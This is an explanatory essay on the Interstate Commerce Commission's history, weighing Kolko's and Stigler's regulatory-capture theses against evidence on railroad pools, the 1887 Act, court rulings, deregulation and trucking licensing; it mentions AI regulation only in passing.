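# The Interstate Commerce Commission, regulatory capture and the case against an AI agency

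## What was the Interstate Commerce Commission?

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) was a United States federal agency that regulated railroads from 1887, and trucking from 1935, until Congress abolished it in 1995. Railroads were the first American industry the federal government regulated, and the commission became a model for later agencies, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. At the height of its powers, the ICC decided what railroads could charge and whether they could open or close lines.

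The commission is also a standard example of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. The historian Gabriel Kolko, in a 1965 book, and the economist George Stigler, in a 1971 article, did most to give it that reputation, and opponents of a federal AI regulator now cite it. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) describes this view and its opposite as rival theories. The private-interest theory holds that regulation is a tool of monopoly and benefits producers, while the public-interest theory holds that governments step in where markets fail and that consumers benefit. In the case of the railroads, the dispute is over whether the commission protected the shippers, who were the farmers and merchants sending freight, or the companies that carried it.

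### Why a shorter trip could cost more

The commission grew out of complaints that railroads charged more for a shorter haul than for a longer one on the same line. The U.S. Supreme Court described a typical example in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (October 1886). A railroad charged $39 to carry 26,000 pounds of freight to New York from Peoria, Illinois, but $65 to carry a load of the same weight and class from Gilman, which was in the same state and 86 miles closer to New York.

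Economists of the time had an explanation, which *When Law and Economics Was a Dangerous Subject* (Giocoli, 2015) traces to Arthur Hadley and Frank Taussig. Most of a railroad's costs are fixed. It must pay for track, bridges and stations however little it carries, and one more carload adds only a small expense. Competition was also uneven. Several railroads might link the same two big cities by routes that passed through different small towns, so a merchant in the city could choose among them, while a farmer in a small town usually could not. *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* (Kanazawa and Noll, 1994) points out that barges widened this difference, because they competed for the grain of the big Midwestern cities and most rural communities had no access to them.

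In a hypothetical example, a railroad runs 900 miles from a western city to the coast, passing villages 600 miles from the coast. Its fixed costs are $1,000,000 a year, and each carload costs another $10 to carry, whether it comes from the city or a village. Competition from other railroads keeps the city price at $15 a carload. If the city sends 100,000 carloads a year, each contributes $5 toward the fixed costs, or $500,000 in total. The villages have to cover the other $500,000. They send 20,000 carloads a year, so each must contribute $25, which makes the village price $35. A village farmer therefore pays more than twice the city price to ship a carload two thirds of the distance.

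Hadley argued that even the farmer was better off this way. If the railroad lost its city traffic, the villages would have to cover the whole million, at $60 a carload, or lose the line. Taussig reached a similar conclusion from costs alone. He argued that no rule could divide the cost of a shared track among the goods that used it, so a railroad had to charge each kind of traffic what it would bear.

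But this reasoning does not limit the village price to $35. A railroad without a rival could keep raising it until farmers gave up shipping, and Kanazawa and Noll note that a secure monopoly could in theory take everything the land earned beyond the minimum needed to keep it in farming. A high price at one station does not show whether the railroad was exploiting a monopoly or only covering its costs. Giocoli explains that the test is whether the railroad's total revenue exceeded its total costs, including a normal return on investment.

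Most of the public saw this as plain abuse. It was a form of rate discrimination, which means charging different customers or places different rates for similar transport. Railroads also discriminated by giving large shippers secret rebates that small farmers had no hope of getting.

### Pools and rate wars

Between the big cities, the problem was instead that prices were too low and unstable for the railroads. American track grew by more than 100,000 miles between 1870 and 1890. *Study Background, Charge, and Approach*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2015 review of rail policy, attributes much of the industry's instability to overbuilding. A railroad with a half-empty line gains from any carload priced above the small added cost of carrying it. In the example, that means any price above $10, but prices near $10 are far too low to keep the track in repair if every railroad charges them.

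Railroads tried to prevent rate cutting by forming pools, in which competitors agreed to share traffic or revenue so that no member gained by undercutting the others. The agreements were voluntary, and the same incentive to cut rates undermined them. Suppose a pool raises the city price from $15 to $25. A member that secretly offers $22 draws carloads away from its partners and clears $12 on each. Every member is tempted to do this, and the discounts are hard to detect.

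The most closely studied pool is the Joint Executive Committee, which set official rates and allotted market shares for freight moving east from Chicago. It was legal at the time. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) uses weekly press reports of whether members were keeping to the agreement. According to these reports, they kept to it in 203 of 328 weeks, including every week of 1880 but only 12 weeks of 1885. Figures from an 1893 Senate report suggest a higher total of 251 weeks. The official grain rate ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents per hundred pounds.

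Porter's *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983) used the same weekly records to test whether the railroads had switched between colluding on prices and competing openly, and found evidence that they had. Mariuzzo and Walsh looked for what set off the switches and found that they were preceded by unexpected movements in New York grain prices, but not by unusual shifts in the members' market shares. This fits a theory in which railroads cannot see one another's discounts, so an unexplained loss of business starts a period of low prices, after which the pool resumes. If the theory is right, the rate wars were partly how the pool disciplined its members, and did not always mean it had collapsed.

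### The Act of 1887

States acted first. Illinois created the first permanent state regulatory agency after adopting a new constitution in 1870, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld states' power to regulate such businesses. The Court then took most of that power away in *Wabash*, holding that the trip from Gilman to New York was commerce among the states, even the part inside Illinois, and that only Congress could regulate it. Congress passed its own law within four months, though historians disagree about who wanted it.

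The U.S. *Interstate Commerce Act* applied to railroads carrying goods or passengers across state lines. It required all charges to be "reasonable and just" but did not define the phrase. A railroad could not charge one customer more than another for a like service "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions", or give any person, place or kind of traffic an undue preference. It had to print its rates, post them in every station and file them with the commission. It could cut a published rate immediately but had to give ten days' notice before raising one. Charging anything other than the published rate was illegal.

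Section 4 dealt with the Gilman problem. It barred a railroad from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it, if both were over the same line, in the same direction and under substantially similar circumstances. The commission could grant exceptions.

The clause did not specify which of the two prices had to change. In the invented example, cutting the village price to $15 would leave the railroad $400,000 short of its fixed costs. A single price of about $18.33 would cover them, but only if the railroad kept its city traffic, which would require rival lines to raise their prices too. Gilligan and colleagues report that after 1887 short-haul rates fell and long-haul rates rose.

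Section 5 banned pools and made each day of a pool's existence a separate offence. The National Archives remark that the Act's terms often contradicted one another, with some meant to stimulate competition and others to penalise it. For example, the short-haul clause discouraged railroads from cutting prices in the cities where they competed, while the ban on pools forbade the main method they had used to try to stop competing.

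Congress created a five-member commission to administer all this. The President appointed the members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three could belong to one party, and none could work for a railroad or own its stock. Anyone could bring a complaint, even if they had suffered no direct damage. The commission could summon witnesses and company papers, publish findings that courts had to treat as correct unless a railroad disproved them, and order a railroad to stop a practice or compensate a shipper. If the railroad refused, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce the order.

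### How the commission lost its powers and gained larger ones

In May 1897, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* that Congress had never given the commission power to prescribe rates. The commission could declare an existing rate unreasonable but could not set its replacement. The court reasoned that so large a power "is never to be implied" and that Congress would have had to grant it explicitly. A railroad that lost a case could therefore replace the condemned rate with a slightly lower one and wait for the next complaint.

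That November, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co.* similarly weakened the short-haul clause. The Court accepted that competition at the more distant point could make circumstances there dissimilar. Such competition was the usual reason for the lower price, so the clause no longer covered most of the cases it was written for. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that the commission had lost authority "to do anything of an effective character". The commission won only one appeal in the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to an encyclopedia entry on the two cases, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*. Across all federal courts, according to Giocoli, railroads that defied the commission's orders on rates won 32 of 35 cases in the Act's first eighteen years.

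Congress rebuilt the commission's powers in stages. The Elkins Act of 1903 targeted secret rebates, and under it a single shipment below the published rate was a violation, as Fetter notes in *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued*. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set a maximum rate after a complaint and a hearing, a power the Court had found it lacked. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 let it suspend a proposed increase while it investigated. That act also made the short-haul clause effective again by striking the words "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions."

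Up to this point the commission had mainly held rates down. Congress passed the Transportation Act of 1920 as it returned the railroads to their owners after wartime federal control. The act let the commission set minimum rates as well as maximum ones, and told it to aim for rates that would earn the industry a fair return. Railroads now needed the commission's approval to merge, to abandon a line or to build one. The requirement for approval to build was entry control, a rule that nobody may start business in a market without official permission. The applicant had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required the new service. According to the National Academies, the test also considered the economic interest of incumbents, the railroads already there. The act also made pools legal again where the commission approved them.

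The rates followed a pattern called value-of-service pricing. Railroads charged high rates for manufactured goods because the owners could afford them, and low rates for coal, corn and wheat, even where a railroad had no competitor and could have charged more. They set these rates together in committees called rate bureaus. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from setting prices together, but the Reed-Bulwinkle Act, which Congress passed over President Truman's veto in 1948, exempted bureaus whose agreements the commission had approved.

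### Deregulation and what happened to rates

Trucks upset this arrangement by taking the high-value freight that had paid the high rates, leaving the railroads with bulk goods at low ones. The National Academies attribute the industry's decline to both truck competition and a regulatory system too rigid to respond to it. The commission was slow to let railroads close little-used lines or charge individual customers different prices. *Slow Train Coming*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, says the decline began before trucking mattered and ties it to heavy regulation. By the 1970s, bankrupt or bailed-out companies were operating about a fifth of the track. Conrail, which the federal government assembled from failed north-eastern lines, needed more than $7 billion in subsidies between 1976 and 1981.

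The Railroad Revitalization and Regulatory Reform Act of 1976 directed the commission to help railroads earn enough to maintain and renew their networks. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 went much further, allowing railroads to sign confidential contracts with individual shippers, which earlier rules against discrimination had prevented. It also ended collective pricing through the rate bureaus, except among railroads that shared a shipment, and sped up line closures. Customers with no alternative to a single railroad could still challenge a rate above 180 percent of the shipment's variable cost, the part that depends on the traffic carried. Congress abolished the commission in 1995 and passed its remaining duties to a smaller body, the Surface Transportation Board. The commission closed on December 31 of that year (American Heritage, 1996).

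Rail rates fell steeply after 1980. The usual measure is revenue per ton-mile, which is what a railroad receives for moving one ton one mile. Using the industry association's statistics, the National Academies reported that it fell from 6.9 cents in 1979 to 3.4 cents in 1995, in 2013 dollars. Economists at the Surface Transportation Board (1998) found that rates fell 46.4 percent after inflation between 1982 and 1996, declining every year.

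These averages overstate what a typical customer saved. Long hauls cost less per mile than short ones, and hauls were getting longer, so the average could drop without anyone's rate changing. The Surface Transportation Board's later method sorts traffic into 70 categories and averages the price changes within them (*Annual Rail Rate Index Study*, 2022). Roman, in *STB's Annual Rail Rate Index Study*, reports that rates on the board's index fell 27 percent between 1985 and 2019, but objects that even this gives an incomplete picture of what shipping by rail costs. The Surface Transportation Board (2000) conceded that part of the earlier fall came from railroads shifting costs onto their customers, though it named productivity as the main cause.

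How much the 1980 Act contributed to the fall in rates is less certain. Among the early studies that the National Academies list, one finds average rates 16 to 19 percent lower in 1987, another finds them unchanged, and a third finds a rise too small to distinguish from zero. The Academies think that even shippers whose rates rose at first probably saw their real rates fall by 10 to 25 percent by the start of the 1990s. Congress also deregulated trucking in 1980, and price competition from trucks helped push rail rates down.

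The National Academies' *Modernizing Freight Rail Regulation* (2015) reports that real rates, after their earlier decline, had been rising since 2000, as the easiest savings ran out and fuel prices fluctuated. The Association of American Railroads' *What Is the Staggers Rail Act of 1980?*, an industry source, says the average rate in 2025 was still 46 percent below that of 1981. Buck's *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted*, a 2025 Yale Law Journal note, argues that favourable assessments of deregulation rely too heavily on the 1980s and 1990s. According to Buck, two pairs of railroads now control at least 80 percent of their respective markets and have used that position to cut service while profits stayed high.

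## Did the railroads want the commission and control it?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965) that the railroads wanted federal regulation to steady their rates and profits. Until then, most historians had described the commission as a victory for farmers and merchants over companies that fought it bitterly. In Kolko's account, the railroads formed pools to end their rate wars, then turned to Washington when the pools failed because members kept cheating. He called the railroads "the most important single advocates of federal regulation" from 1877 to 1916, a line quoted in Harbeson's critical review article, *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916: Conspiracy or Public Interest?* (1967).

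Kolko's claim was narrower than many later retellings. According to Harbeson, Kolko accepted that the railroads did not deliberately start the movement for regulation and that no law could have passed without support from shippers. But shippers disagreed about what they wanted, and Kolko argued that the railroads could always find some group of shippers to argue for their position. He also thought railroads preferred a federal commission to state commissions, which they found punitive and harder to influence.

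Much of his evidence came from railroad men's public testimony and private letters. He observed that few of them opposed legislation "on any terms" at House hearings in 1882. He also quoted a letter to a congressman from Charles Francis Adams Jr., who headed the Union Pacific Railroad. Adams wrote that if Congress created an efficient board of commissioners, "they could work out of it whatever was necessary."

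Kolko saw the railroads as a case of what he called political capitalism, in which businesses use politics to get the stability they can't get through competition. He was a socialist and meant this as a criticism of capitalism, but libertarians used his work to criticize government. The economist Murray Rothbard praised him and gave a similar account in the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*. More recently, Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), a post on a free-market blog, approvingly quotes the economist Randall Holcombe's claim that the ICC "cartelized the industry".

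Other opponents of regulation argue almost the opposite. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says a century of severe regulation nearly ruined the railroads. An agency could both serve the railroads and nearly ruin them, but hardly in the same years, so Kolko's thesis has to be tested one period at a time.

### Who backed the Act of 1887?

Historians before Kolko had credited several groups with bringing about the Act. Lee Benson's *Merchants, Farmers, and Railroads* (1955) gave the leading role to New York merchants. Other historians pointed to independent oil producers, who persuaded a Pennsylvania congressman to introduce a bill in 1876 against rebates and rate discrimination. Kolko replied that a lawyer for the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad had apparently written that bill.

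Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, two free-market writers, traced this claim in a 2015 article for Econlib. Kolko had taken it from another historian, who had taken it from an unsigned newspaper column published four years after the bill. The column mentioned the lawyer to explain why the same railroad's spokesman was now supporting a similar bill. But another newspaper reported that day that the spokesman, who was the railroad's president, had given the newer bill "one of the severest poundings it has yet had".

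Bradley and Donway also accuse Kolko of changing the meaning of testimony by Albert Fink, who ran the railroads' pools. Kolko quoted Fink as saying in 1882 that the "first step" should be to legalise pooling. In the full passage, they say, Fink was describing what Congress should do if voluntary efforts failed and it had to act. On the next page, he advised the government not to step in for the moment, "and perhaps not at any time".

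Fink's record is more mixed than that. Rothbard cites earlier testimony in which Fink proposed clauses for a federal law, including one under which competing railroads "shall jointly establish a tariff", and wanted a federal commission to oversee the pools. *The Political Capitalism of Gabriel Kolko* (Burt, 2015) says that by 1885 Fink was asking Congress to make the courts enforce pooling agreements that railroads had entered voluntarily, and warning it not to impose such agreements. Most courts refused to enforce pooling agreements because they considered them contrary to the public interest.

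Fink did want the government to help by making pools enforceable, but the Act of 1887 banned them. This is the biggest problem with Kolko's account of the Act's origins, because Congress did the opposite of what the railroads had most clearly asked for.

Bradley and Donway object more generally that Kolko confused accepting a mild rule with wanting a strong one. Adams had earlier headed the Massachusetts railroad commission, which could investigate and publish its findings but not give orders. He began his 1885 testimony to a Senate committee by recommending a federal commission of the same kind. When the senators made clear they wanted something stronger, he agreed to some minor rules, such as a ban on free passes, and advised them to build slowly. He had already explained to the congressman that accepting a somewhat more powerful commission could head off "a demand for extreme legislation".

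Adams's letter therefore shows that he preferred a mild law to a harsh one, but not that he preferred it to no law at all. Kolko could still be partly right, because railroad men who talked Congress out of a harsher law would have shaped the one it passed.

Votes in Congress are a better guide to who supported the Act than speeches by railroad presidents. By 1886 Congress had two rival bills, one in the House sponsored by John Reagan of Texas and one in the Senate, friendlier to the railroads, sponsored by Shelby Cullom of Illinois. Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, analysed how House members voted on these bills and on earlier proposals.

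On July 30, 1886, the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 votes to 104. Members from the former Confederacy supported Reagan's bill 57 to 4, while only 5 percent of New England's voting members and 18 percent of those from the Middle Atlantic states did. It would have lost without the South. Kolko said little about this support and suggested that southern merchants opposed regulation. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that southern members may have backed the bill because northern investors increasingly controlled the southern railroads, so lower rates would move money from North to South.

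Poole and Rosenthal also compared two ways of predicting each member's vote. One used economic conditions in the member's state or district, such as the value of farmland and the return on railroad investment. The other used the member's voting record on all issues. On the choice between the Reagan and Cullom bills, the economic measures classified 81 percent of votes correctly and the voting records 92 percent. They conclude that the vote followed a broader division over large corporations, with the South on one side and New England on the other.

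One of their results is especially hard to reconcile with Kolko's argument. In the final House vote of January 1887, members from states where railroads earned higher returns were less likely to support the Act, even after controlling for the members' general voting records. This suggests that the railroads either were not the Act's main advocates or failed to persuade the members from the states where railroads were most profitable.

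Roll-call votes don't record any bargaining that came before them, as Poole and Rosenthal acknowledge. In *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast focus on that bargaining and argue that the Act was neither purely a cartel device nor purely a remedy for railroad abuses. Short-haul shippers were strong in the House and railroads in the Senate, and neither chamber could pass a law alone.

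The terms of the Act fit this reading. In the three economists' model, railroads opposed both the ban on pools and the short-haul clause, but preferred a commission to fixed rules that courts would enforce. Congress adopted the ban, the clause and the commission. Edward Purcell had reached a similar conclusion in 1967. He argued that the Act came from many business groups that felt threatened by the new national economy, with no single group in charge.

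### Did the commission steady the cartel?

Railroads could have benefited from the Act even if they had not asked for it. The Act banned secret discounts, which had broken up the pools. Paul MacAvoy's *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965) examined whether the eastern railroads' cartel worked better after the law took effect. In *The Uncertain Welfare Effects of Railroad Competition and Railroad Regulation, 1870-1900* (2016), Priest credits MacAvoy with detecting and measuring cheating on cartel prices, chiefly for grain shipped from Chicago to New York.

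Gilligan and colleagues group MacAvoy with Kolko among the writers who held that the commission sustained railroad monopolies. As evidence, such writers most often cite the fact that long-haul rates became higher and steadier after 1887. Richard Zerbe questioned whether the figures supported the conclusion, and Thomas Ulen argued that other causes, including general market conditions, could explain the increase.

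The starting date also matters. The Joint Executive Committee's members spent most of 1885 in a rate war, so rates would probably have risen from that year's level with or without a commission.

Gilligan and colleagues have a different explanation for the higher long-haul rates, which doesn't require a cartel. The invented railroad charges $15 a carload from the city and $35 from the villages, and only just covers its costs. If the short-haul clause makes it charge everyone the same price, it breaks even at about $18.33. At $20, it makes a profit of $200,000 if traffic does not change. The city merchants pay $500,000 more, which covers both that profit and the $300,000 the villagers save.

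The clause also gives the railroad a reason not to cut the city price again. Before the Act, a one-dollar cut didn't affect what the railroad earned in the villages. Under the clause, the same cut also costs it a dollar on each of 20,000 village carloads. Every railroad with local traffic faces a similar penalty, so long-haul prices can rise without any agreement among railroads.

To see who gained in practice, the three economists examined monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888. They looked for unusual movements in the autumn of 1886, when *Wabash* was decided, and in the spring of 1887, when the commission began work. Across the two periods, shares in coal-mining companies, which were major short-haul shippers, gained 15.8 percent more than general market conditions would predict. Southern railroads gained 13.1 percent and the members of the Joint Executive Committee 11 percent. Western,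 Iowa and mainly short-haul railroads gained between 2 and 5 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The economists estimated, in what they call a crude calculation, that the railroads' expected future profits rose by $461.3 million in total.

These figures do not fit the cartel theory. If the Act's main effect was to rescue failing pools, the railroads with the weakest pools should have gained most, but the largest gain went to the southern railroads, which had the most successful pool of the period. Across the five railroad groups, the weakness of a pool did not predict how much its members gained. Railroads that earned high returns, which the economists treat as a sign of local monopoly, gained more, and those in regions where farmers had more influence over state regulation gained less.

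Five groups are a small sample for such conclusions. Also, 10 of the southern railroads' 13.1 points came in the two months around *Wabash*, the Supreme Court decision that freed interstate traffic from state regulation. Investors may have been welcoming the end of state control more than the prospect of a federal commission. In later work, the three economists found that the commission's early rulings on the short-haul clause took back some of the railroads' gains, which does not fit their theory that the clause produced those gains. They still concluded that several interests had benefited.

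The strongest support for Kolko comes from Prager's *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (1989), which found that railroad shares rose significantly when the Act passed and fell when court decisions in the 1890s stripped the commission of much of its power. The rise alone could mean that investors were relieved that the law was mild. The later fall is harder to explain unless they thought a working commission was good for railroads.

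Share prices have limits as evidence. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that stock-price tests had little ability to detect an effect, because investors had usually anticipated the announcements. This is a stronger reason to doubt studies that find no effect than studies that find one, but it also makes it hard to know which news moved the price. Even a correct estimate measures what investors expected, which may differ from what railroad managers had lobbied for.

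The railroads fought the commission's rate orders in court and nearly always won. This seems to contradict Prager's result, since it is odd that they worked so hard to disable the commission if it was good for them. One explanation is that each railroad, like a member of a pool, gained when the commission held its rivals to their published rates but also gained by escaping orders against itself. The lawsuits are therefore compatible with a commission that helped the industry as a whole, but not with one that took instructions from it.

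The record of appointments also doesn't suggest that railroads chose the commissioners. *The Novice Administrative State* (2022) covers every member of the ICC and four other federal commissions from 1887 to 1935, and finds that presidents mainly sought a balance of parties and regions, at least until the late 1920s. Commissioners chosen this way could still have favoured the railroads.

### What happened when the commission gained real power?

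The Elkins Act of 1903, which targeted secret rebates, fits Kolko's thesis well. Railroads disliked rebates because large shippers could extract them by playing one line against another, and Fink had favoured outlawing them more than twenty years earlier. Harbeson, though a critic of Kolko, concedes that suppressing secret discounts makes it easier for a few large companies to keep prices up without a formal agreement. Railroad earnings rose as the discounts disappeared, but Harbeson adds that nobody had shown that the Act significantly raised published rates or led to unreasonable profits.

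The Hepburn Act of 1906 fits Kolko's account much less well. Burt, a former railroad executive, argues that Kolko overlooked the commission's role in getting the act passed. After the Supreme Court took away most of its authority in the 1890s, the commission spent nearly a decade asking Congress for more, with the support of prominent economists. Its chief statistician, Henry Carter Adams, drafted parts of the 1906 law.

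Some railroad leaders were asking for legal pools in the same years. The commission and its allies used that request to argue that the commission needed power to limit rates, to protect the public if pools became legal. President Theodore Roosevelt abandoned the pooling proposal in December 1905, and Congress then gave the commission power over maximum rates without legalizing pools, which remained illegal until 1920. Burt says Kolko never really explained why railroads that were supposedly in control got rate limits but not legal pools.

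Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) makes the opposite case to Kolko's for the years that followed. Martin argued that the commission refused to let rates keep up with rising costs, so the railroads could not attract the investment they needed. In his account, the industry was close to collapse when the federal government took it over at the end of 1917.

The commission's decisions support at least the first part of this. Harbeson lists the main cases in which railroads sought general rate increases between 1911 and 1917. The commission rejected the increases in both 1911 cases, one for eastern railroads and one for western, and granted only part of what the railroads wanted in the later cases.

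It is harder to say how much damage this did. Inflation-adjusted rates fell from the 1880s until 1917–18, but railroads were becoming more productive and could afford to charge less. The war also strained the network in 1917. The economist George Hilton wrote a scathing review of Martin's book in which, by Burt's account, he dismissed any history of regulation that did not start from the theory of cartels. But the rate cases count against Kolko even if Martin is wrong about the collapse, because the commission repeatedly ruled against the railroads on rates, the issue they cared about most.

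### How much of Kolko's thesis survives?

Maury Klein, a railroad historian, wrote in 1994 that Kolko's version of the capture thesis "has been pretty thoroughly demolished". He seems right about the claim that railroads were the chief sponsors of regulation from 1877 to 1916. The South supplied the most reliable votes for the Reagan bill, the final Act banned the pools that railroads wanted to legalise, and the commission gained its strongest powers before the war either over the railroads' objections or without the concession they had sought in return.

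Klein's verdict goes too far if it also applies to the claim that some railroads benefited. Investors appear to have expected the early commission to be good for railroads, especially for southern lines and those running east from Chicago. The evidence for western and Iowa lines is weak. The gains probably shrank after the court decisions of the 1890s, and the end of rebates in 1903 brought another gain. There is little sign that the commission served the railroads between 1906 and 1917.

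The Transportation Act of 1920 best matches Kolko's description, and Congress passed it four years after the period his book covers. Its legal pools, minimum rates and target of a fair return offered the stability that Kolko thought the railroads had always wanted. By then the railroads had spent more than a decade under a commission that held their rates down, and had just come out of federal control.

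## What did Stigler claim, and does the commission's record bear him out?

Kolko's thesis was about one industry over forty years, while Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, made a claim about regulation in general. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and ..." He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them. He treated regulation as a product that industries seek and politicians supply in exchange for votes and money.

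### What can an industry get from the state?

Stigler began with the government's power to coerce, which no private company has, and listed four ways an industry can profit from it. The most obvious is a subsidy. American airlines had received $1.5 billion in airmail subsidies by 1968. But a subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it.

For this reason Stigler expected that an industry with enough political power would seek the second benefit, control over entry. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. The third benefit is a curb on substitutes, such as the suppression of margarine that butter producers would like from the government. The fourth is price-fixing, which an industry may need even when newcomers can't get in. A trucking firm can add trucks under the licence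 it already has, so existing firms could still compete away their profits unless an agency also controlled prices.

Stigler used limits on oil imports to show why an industry might prefer regulation to a cash subsidy. The limits cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, though by his figures $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He argued that the industry preferred the limits because existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

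Stigler thought there were limits to what an industry could get from regulation. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, against 3.8 percent for the largest. Official procedures also cause costly delays, and politics gives outsiders a say in the industry's decisions. One of his examples was the closure of unprofitable railroad lines, which the commission controlled.

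### Why would a small group beat a large one?

Stigler argued that a democracy can keep a rule that costs the majority more than the industry gains, because most voters have too little at stake to find out about the rule, let alone fight it.

Suppose a rule raises the prices that 100 trucking firms can charge, costing 10 million households $10 a year each, or $100 million in total. The firms gain $60 million of this, or $600,000 each, and the other $40 million is wasted on things like empty return trips. A household that spent an evening studying the rule and writing to Congress would give up more than $10 worth of time, with almost no chance of changing the result. A firm could spend $100,000 on lobbying and still come out $500,000 ahead if the rule passed, and the 100 firms together could raise $10 million this way.

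The households could match that sum with a dollar each. But each household would save its $10 if the campaign succeeded, whether or not it contributed, so few would pay. Firms also have a reason to let others pay. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups overcome this problem, and offered only the "plausible" conjecture that an industry with fewer, larger firms can put more into lobbying.

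Elections do not solve the problem either, because voters choose one representative for all issues at once. If ten industries each obtained a rule like this one, a household would lose $100 a year. A candidate who promised to repeal all ten would face opposition from ten determined, well-funded industries, while the households that would benefit would barely have noticed the rules.

### Stigler's two tests

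Stigler's first test concerned the weight limits that states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances. If railroads influenced the limits, the limits should have been strictest in states where the average rail shipment travelled a short distance. Stigler also expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good.

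The results mostly matched his predictions. Where the average rail haul was 100 miles longer, the weight limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks, after allowing for the other two factors. The three factors together accounted for half of the variation among states in four-wheel limits and a quarter of the variation in six-wheel limits. Stigler wrote that all three were statistically significant, but in his table road quality was not significant for six-wheel trucks.

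Legislators who cared only about safety might have produced the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, a chapter reviewing the article's influence, that thinly populated states would have both longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. Safety is a harder explanation to apply to Texas and Louisiana, which limited a truck to a load of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. A truck that links two stations does no more damage to the road, but it does compete with the railroad.

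In his second test, Stigler looked at when states began licensing eleven occupations, including barbers, lawyers and embalmers. He predicted that licensing would come earlier where an occupation made up more of the workforce, which gave it more votes, and where more of its members lived in large cities, which made them easier to organise. Only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he predicted. When he combined the occupations, living in cities mattered but the occupation's size did not. Stigler called the results "not robust." Carrigan and Coglianese add that states may have introduced licences first where customers most needed protection from bad practitioners, and that those places could also have been cities.

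Stigler also compared licensed and unlicensed professions. In 1960 the licensed ones earned $8,741 on average and the unlicensed ones $5,768. He theorized that high earners had more to gain from licensing and so were more likely to obtain it. But he only assumed that the licensed professions had already earned more before licensing.

### What did Stigler say about the commission?

The commission appears in the article only as an illustration, and neither test involved it. Stigler used its annual reports to show that the number of licensed trucking and bus companies was falling. In his conclusion, he wrote that economists had denounced the commission's "pro-railroad policies" so often that the complaint had become a cliché. He thought the complaint made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, the commissioners would keep serving the carriers until someone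 changed the commission's political support and stopped rewarding commissioners for that service.

Stigler gave no evidence that the commission favoured the railroads. He assumed his readers already believed it, and his references do not include Kolko. His article explains why a commission might serve railroads but does not test whether this one did, so it is not independent evidence for Kolko's thesis.

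Political scientists had already described how an industry could gradually come to dominate an agency that a legislature had created for a real public purpose. Samuel Huntington made this argument about the commission in a 1952 article, *The Marasmus of the ICC* (marasmus means wasting away), and Marver Bernstein made it about regulatory commissions generally in a 1955 book. Stigler thought industries usually want the regulation from the start. Closer supervision might prevent the decline that Huntington and Bernstein described, but in Stigler's account an agency that favours the industry is doing the job it was created to do.

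Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, found the story of gradual decline unconvincing. He asked why an industry strong enough to take over an agency could not have prevented its creation. He also thought the commission's history showed the opposite pattern, because he accepted that the Act of 1887 was largely meant to prop up the railroads' cartels, while later laws such as the Hepburn Act were less favourable to the railroads.

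The evidence on who backed the 1887 Act undermines the first half of that argument. The commission also held railroad rates down between 1906 and 1917 and became more protective of the railroads only after 1920, which is closer to the order Huntington and Bernstein would predict. But the 1920 change came from a new law rather than a slow decline inside the agency, so it looks more like Stigler's account, in which industries get what they want from legislators.

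### Trucking from 1935 to 1980

The best evidence that the commission served an industry comes from trucking. Moore, in *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation* (1991), says that the railroads, state regulators and the commission pressed for federal regulation of trucking, while the truckers opposed it until the mid-1930s. By then a New Deal law had let truckers agree on rules that restricted competition. After the Supreme Court struck that law down, the American Trucking Associations began to support regulation, and Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. The railroads had wanted to restrict a substitute for rail, as Stigler's theory predicts, but it was the truckers who benefited.

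The act let firms already in business keep operating if they could document their past service. The commission read this strictly and granted fewer than a third of some 89,000 applications, turning away many existing truckers. New firms needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity and had to prove that their service was needed, as a railroad did when building a new line. The commission would not consider an application if another trucker already had permission to offer the service. Even if nobody was offering it, an incumbent could block the newcomer by saying it was willing to.

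The certificates specified routes and goods in detail. A trucker with permission to carry tiles to another city might have to drive home empty. According to Econlib, a firm licensed to go from Cleveland to Buffalo could buy another firm's right to go from Buffalo to Pittsburgh, but it then had to carry freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, although the direct road was much shorter. Truckers also had to file their rates thirty days in advance. If a competitor objected to a rate, the commission normally suspended it and investigated.

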